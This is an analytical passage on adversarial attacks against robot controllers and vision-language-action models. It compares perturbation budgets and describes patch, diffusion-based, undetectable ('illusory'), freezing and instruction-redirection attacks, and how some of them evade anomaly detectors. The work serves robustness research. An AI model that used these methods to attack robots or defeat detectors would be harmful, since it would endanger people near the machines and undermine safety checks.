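The pixels in an image share one scale, but a robot's readings mix metres, radians and radians per second. Zhang and colleagues apply their l-infinity budget to normalised readings. Normalising usually means subtracting a reading's average and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, so a budget of $\epsilon$ allows an error of up to $\epsilon\sigma_i$ in the original units. Fan and colleagues apply their budget to the raw readings, and Xiao and colleagues scale all observations to between 0 and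 1.

Suppose a robot's height has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and a range of 0.8 metres, and a joint's velocity has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second and a range of 20. A budget of 0.075 then allows these errors:

| Readings | Height (metres) | Joint velocity (radians per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by standard deviation | 0.0075 | 0.15 |
| Raw | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Scaled to between 0 and 1 | 0.06 | 1.5 |

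The raw budget allows ten times as much height error as the first budget, but only half as much velocity error. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so robustness to one doesn't imply robustness to the other.

Normalisation puts the readings on a common scale, but it bases the budget on how much a reading varies, not on how accurate the sensor is. An inaccurate sensor whose reading hardly changes in normal use gets a tiny error allowance. If each controller's standard deviations come from its own episodes, a controller with a steadier gait also faces smaller physical errors than another controller for the same robot at the same $\epsilon$.

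Zhang and colleagues' perturbation budgets range from 0.05 for Walker2d, a simulated walker, to 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target. This thirtyfold difference is hard to explain by sensor accuracy alone.

Some inputs have no physical unit. The wheeled robot that Fan and colleagues drove off its track received 130 numbers, of which 128 were codes that a separate network computed from the camera image. Their budget of 0.1 limits the change to each code but doesn't correspond to a fixed change in the image, and there may be no image that would produce the altered codes.

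### A separate limit for each sensor

Chen and colleagues tested how much each reading matters to a PPO controller for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. They added a constant to one of its 11 readings at a time and averaged the total reward over 20 episodes. Without any error, the reward was 3,548. The results for four of the readings were:

| Added constant | Height | Torso angle | Vertical velocity | Torso angular velocity |
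|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,283 | 3,581 | 3,435 | 3,476 |
| 0.2 | 2,169 | 3,576 | 3,035 | 3,396 |
| 0.3 | 1,501 | 3,469 | 1,968 | 1,627 |
| 0.4 | 1,094 | 3,584 | 995 | 415 |

An l-infinity ball of radius 0.2 allows the harmful error in height as well as the harmless one in torso angle.

Better units alone wouldn't fix this, because no single conversion factor makes the angular velocity and height sensors equally sensitive at every size of error. An angular velocity error of 0.2 did about as much damage as a height error of 0.06, but an angular velocity error of 0.3 did about as much as a height error of 0.28. The test also used only constant, positive errors, so it doesn't prove that the torso angle is safe from an attacker who changes the error at each step.

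Chen and colleagues therefore give every sensor its own limit and let the limits change with the state of the robot. Their perturbation set, the performance-degradation non-uniform uncertainty set (PD-NUUS), is a box around the true state $s$:

$$B_r(s) = \{\tilde{s} : |\tilde{s}_i - s_i| \le r_i(s) \text{ for every reading } i\}.$$

The evaluator chooses a tolerance $\beta$, the largest acceptable loss of discounted return, instead of a radius. The method then tries to maximize the average sum of the limits $r_i(s)$ while ensuring that no attacker who stays within them can cause a loss greater than $\beta$.

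An exact solution is out of reach, because the loss depends on the states that the robot would visit under attack. Chen and colleagues average over the states it visits without an attack and count any large change in the action probabilities as extra loss, with a weight $\alpha$. They then approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the perturbation. This gives each reading an estimated cost of

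$$|g_i(s)|\, r_i + \tfrac{1}{2} M_i(s)\, r_i^2,$$

where $g_i$ measures how fast the loss changes when reading $i$ moves slightly, and $M_i$ measures how quickly that rate grows. The largest total allowance comes from raising every limit until a further increase would cost the same everywhere. Calling that common cost $\kappa$, the solution is

$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}.$$

If $\kappa = 1$ and two readings both have $|g_i| = 0.2$, the one with $M_i = 2$ gets a limit of 0.4 and the one with $M_i = 20$ gets a limit of 0.04. A larger tolerance raises $\kappa$, which enlarges the boxes.

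The tests of PD-NUUS covered three simulated robots, four training methods and four tolerances, for a total of 48 settings. In 37 of these (77%), the greatest loss under four attacks stayed within the tolerance. A fixed l-infinity budget of 0.05 led to losses from 0.6 to 85 on the same controllers. In two of the settings where PD-NUUS exceeded the tolerance, the loss was about 128 and the tolerance was 40. The four attacks may not have found the worst perturbation, so the true share within tolerance could be lower.

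The result also depends on $\alpha$, which Chen and colleagues set separately for each robot and training method. For one Hopper controller at a tolerance of 40, raising $\alpha$ from 0.0075 to 0.02 reduced the loss from 128 to 18.

Discounting hides much of the damage from an attack. For a Hopper controller trained with SA-PPO, the strongest planning attack reduced the discounted return from 256 to 227, a drop of 29, which is within the tolerance of 40. The undiscounted reward fell from 3,203 to 1,198. Chen and colleagues suggest using the average return per step instead.

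A set built this way estimates how much error the controller can tolerate, not how much error the sensors make. An engineer can compare that estimate with the accuracy of the real sensors. Two controllers tested this way don't face the same perturbations, because the more robust one gets larger boxes.

### Patterns placed in front of the camera

An attacker who can't reach the wire between the camera and the controller can still change what the camera sees. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes attacks on stereo vision by a team led by computer scientist Sara Rampazzi. A stereo system matches each point in the left camera's image with the same point in the right camera's. The difference between the point's positions in the two images, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects.

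Stripes produce several matches that look equally good. Suppose the distance in metres is 210 divided by the disparity in pixels, so an object 7 metres away has a disparity of 30. If its stripes repeat every 12 pixels, disparities of 18 and 42 fit just as well, and the system may place the object at 11.7 metres or at 5.

Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of the patterned vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. An ordinary fence also has regular stripes, so the error can occur without an attacker.

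A patch's effect depends on the details of its pattern. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a small patch with a simple repeating pattern at a distance of 7 metres, and the system estimated the distance almost correctly, at 7.1 metres. The paper's stronger attack optimises the spacing within the patch. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covers an object with a texture that blends it into the background from many viewing angles. In a complete driving system, such textures led to missed obstacles and faulty route planning.

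These changes are large in every norm. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and a patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value by 0.5. The last column gives the radii matched to an l-infinity budget of 4/255:

| Norm | Size of the patch | Matched radius |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| l2 | 43 | 6.1 |
| l1 | 3,750 | 2,361 |

The l1 norm comes closest to allowing the patch, because the patch covers only 5% of the image. A limit on the patch's area describes this attacker better than any of the three norms. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses such a limit for attacks on robots, with one small patch that may contain anything the attacker can print.

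An adversarial patch fits the state-adversarial model in one respect: it changes the observations, but the robot still moves according to its true state. However, the attacker chooses the pattern only once, and its effect on the image then varies with distance, angle and light. An attacker who intercepts the sensor data can choose a new perturbation at every step.

Xiao and colleagues printed a patch to attack a small wheeled robot that used a DQN to navigate by camera. To make the patch robust, they computed it over many random crops, rotations and changes of brightness and contrast. With the patch directly in front of the robot, the attack succeeded 55% of the time over 50 viewing angles when they had computed the patch with the controller's parameters, and 50% when they had only queried the controller. In other positions, success fell to between 29% and 48%.

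Camera damage is even harder to describe with a fixed ball. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who scratch the lens. The same scratch affects the image differently as the scene and lighting change, so the perturbation depends on the true observation.

### Changing what the picture means

An attacker with access to the image can also replace it with a realistic picture of a different situation. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated car approaching a crossing. PGD with an l-infinity budget of 15/255 covered the picture with visible noise but left the pedestrians in place. The paper's own attack, SHIFT, removed the pedestrians.

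SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic images. The attacker trains the model on recordings of the undisturbed environment. During the attack, two signals steer each false image as the model generates it. One pushes the image towards making the controller choose an action with a low estimated value in the true state, as in a critic attack. The other comes from an anomaly detector and pushes the image towards looking normal.

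Sun and colleagues call an image realistic if it lies within a small l2 distance of some state that the environment can produce. Their definition still uses norm balls, but the attacker may use the ball around any possible state, whereas the usual model allows only the ball around the true state.

SHIFT reduced the reward by more than half in various environments and defeated defences that had withstood norm-bounded attacks. Sun and colleagues conclude that those defences had seemed strong because norm-bounded attacks can barely change the meaning of an image. Their explanation is convincing for small l-infinity budgets but less so for l1 and l2 budgets, since an l1 attack on Pong can draw a fake ball. But removing a pedestrian from an image takes a much larger budget, because a pedestrian covers far more pixels than a ball. SHIFT also assumes a powerful attacker who knows the controller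 and its defences and sees the true state at every step.

Ordinary changes in the surroundings can be just as large. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Among other changes to the simulated robot-arm tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, it varies the colour and direction of the light, and turns the camera by 2 to 10 degrees or moves it up to twice as far away.

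Making an image 10% brighter changes pixel values by up to 0.1, more than six times an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Turning the camera by 2 degrees shifts the picture by about 7 pixels if 224 pixels cover a 60-degree view. A pixel near a sharp edge can then go from black to white, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), success rates in the LIBERO-Plus tests fell from over 90% to below 30% when the camera changed. Newer models handle some of the other changes better. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost only 1.6 percentage points to changes in lighting, 1.1 to new backgrounds and 0.5 to sensor noise. The model in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) kept working on a real robot while a person moved the camera by hand, but it failed when an object was at the edge of the picture or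 the arm blocked the view.

None of these tests searches for the worst lighting or camera angle, so they measure robustness to typical changes. A model that loses half a point to random sensor noise may still fail under an attack of the same size.

### Readings that break the laws of motion

A perturbation can be small in every norm and still be easy to detect from consecutive readings. Suppose the cart in the pole-balancing task is standing still, and an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 adds 0.05 to its position at one step and subtracts 0.05 at the next. The reported position changes by 0.1 in 0.02 seconds, which implies a speed of 5 units per second. The velocity reading can be wrong by at most 0.05, so a simple consistency check would detect the mismatch.

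If the attacker adds 0.05 to the position at every step, the norm is the same but this check finds nothing, because the cart's equations of motion don't depend on where it is on the track. The error also does little harm, because 0.05 is small compared with the 2.4 units from the centre to the end of the track. A constant error in the pole's angle is more dangerous but easier to detect. The controller holds the reported angle at zero while the cart accelerates, but a pole that was actually upright would tip backwards.

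Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, replace the norm limit with a limit on detectability. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of the observations and actions in a normal episode, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under an attack $\nu$. The attacker solves

$$\min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon,$$

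where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At $\epsilon = 0$, the two distributions are identical, and no statistical test of what the controller sees and does can beat guessing. The individual false readings can be as large as the attacker likes.

Their simplest example has one decision and two possible starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Each state requires a different action. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the expected return from 1 to 0, but this changes how often each state is reported, which makes the attack detectable. The undetectable attacker always lies in the first state and lies half of the time in the second. The controller then sees a report of the first state in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of episodes, the same as without an attack. It still earns 1/6 on average, so the attacker does less damage by staying undetectable.

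In larger tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that these attacks could harm controllers equipped with anomaly detectors that caught the earlier attacks. A small study with human observers gave a similar result. Such attacks are difficult to train with images, and Sun and colleagues say the method doesn't scale to them.

SHIFT approximates the same idea for images by generating each frame from the preceding ones. One version follows the real history and changes a detail, such as the pedestrians. The other shows the controller an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crossing. Its frames are consistent with each other, but they can drift far from the car's real surroundings, so an independent sensor could expose the attack.

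Robots often have joint sensors as well as cameras. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) proposes a defence that compares the camera's view of the robot with the joint sensor readings. The defence mainly targets patches that disrupt the model's perception of the robot and, according to the paper, can't stop every attack. For instance, an attacker could hide an obstacle without changing how the arm appears on camera.

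### Attacks on camera-driven robots

Small l-infinity perturbations can make current vision-language-action models (VLAs) fail in simulation. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) limits the change to 4/255 and uses six gradient steps. The average failure rate on the LIBERO tasks approached 100%. Each step took about 0.06 seconds, so computing a new perturbation takes roughly a third of a second. That may be too slow to attack a robot that processes several new images a second, unless the attacker reuses perturbations.

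As with game-playing controllers, the objective matters a great deal. *FreezeVLA* (2025) looks for a bounded perturbation that makes the robot stop moving whatever instruction it receives. The average success rates over four groups of LIBERO tasks were:

| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| Optimised over several instructions | 49.0% | 92.0% | 25.4% |
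| FreezeVLA | 65.1% | 93.2% | 54.2% |

Testing only with PGD would have made $\pi_0$ look almost immune. FreezeVLA also searches for instructions that make freezing difficult and then optimises the image against them, which more than doubled the attack's success rate on $\pi_0$ compared with ordinary instructions.

Results also depend on how a study counts successful attacks. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tests patches on four OpenVLA models, each trained on one group of LIBERO tasks, and on Hume, which has a different architecture. It counts every failed episode as a successful attack, even if the robot would have failed without the patch.

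That can inflate the figures considerably. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), unattacked OpenVLA models completed 76.5% of LIBERO tasks on average, but only 53.7% of the long ones. By the first paper's measure, an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of about 46% on the long tasks. The second paper avoids this by excluding cases that were unsuitable for attack from the start.

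Its own attack makes small edits to the instruction, not the image, so that the robot carries out a different task. The size of an edit is the number of characters changed. A norm bound on pixel values doesn't limit this attack, so a certificate for the camera input gives no protection against it.

### Attacks on legged robots

Legged robots have less time to recover from a mistake. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested false readings on two four-legged robots, ANYmal and Aliengo. ANYmal became unstable after about 1.2 seconds and collapsed by 1.5 seconds. Aliengo began to stumble at about 1.5 seconds and lost its balance within two seconds.

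The perturbations concentrated on certain readings and rose and fell regularly, possibly in time with the robot's steps. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' view that the same error can be harmless when a robot is stable and dangerous when it is about to fall. An l-infinity budget allows the same error at both moments.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Shi and colleagues that combined low-magnitude sequences of false observations, altered commands and physical pushes. Together, these made advanced walking controllers fail, including ones for ANYmal, even when each type of attack alone was ineffective. A certificate for the observations covers only cases where the commands are genuine and nobody pushes the robot.

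Some researchers make the attacks more realistic. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains a walking controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, against a second network that learns to make the robot fall. A norm ball alone would let the perturbation reverse direction at every step, which real disturbances rarely do, so a penalty discourages the second network from changing it abruptly.

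### Certificates as a minimum requirement

One reply to these examples is that norm certificates were never meant to cover every threat. If a real sensor can produce every perturbation in a small ball, a controller that fails inside the ball isn't safe to use with that sensor. Robustness inside the ball is then a minimum requirement, though it doesn't show that the controller can withstand patches, false instructions or a moved camera. The VLAs that failed at 4/255 don't meet this requirement when an attacker can alter the image data.

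Certificates also complement anomaly detection. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that randomized smoothing can protect against small l2 perturbations, while a detector can recognise many large ones and switch the robot to a safe fallback. Their illusory attacks evade both defences because they are large but look normal. They therefore recommend protecting the hardware and the system as a whole, as well as the controller's software.

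The reply holds only if every error in the ball could actually occur. An l-infinity ball for Hopper includes height readings that jump up and down at every step and contradict the velocity readings. A controller that fails only under such readings might be safe with real sensors, and training it to resist them could worsen its ordinary performance for no benefit. Limits based on the measured accuracy of each sensor, which can already be used in Everett and colleagues' certificates, remove part of this problem. But these limits still apply to each time step separately, so they can't exclude a sequence of readings that no moving robot could produce.
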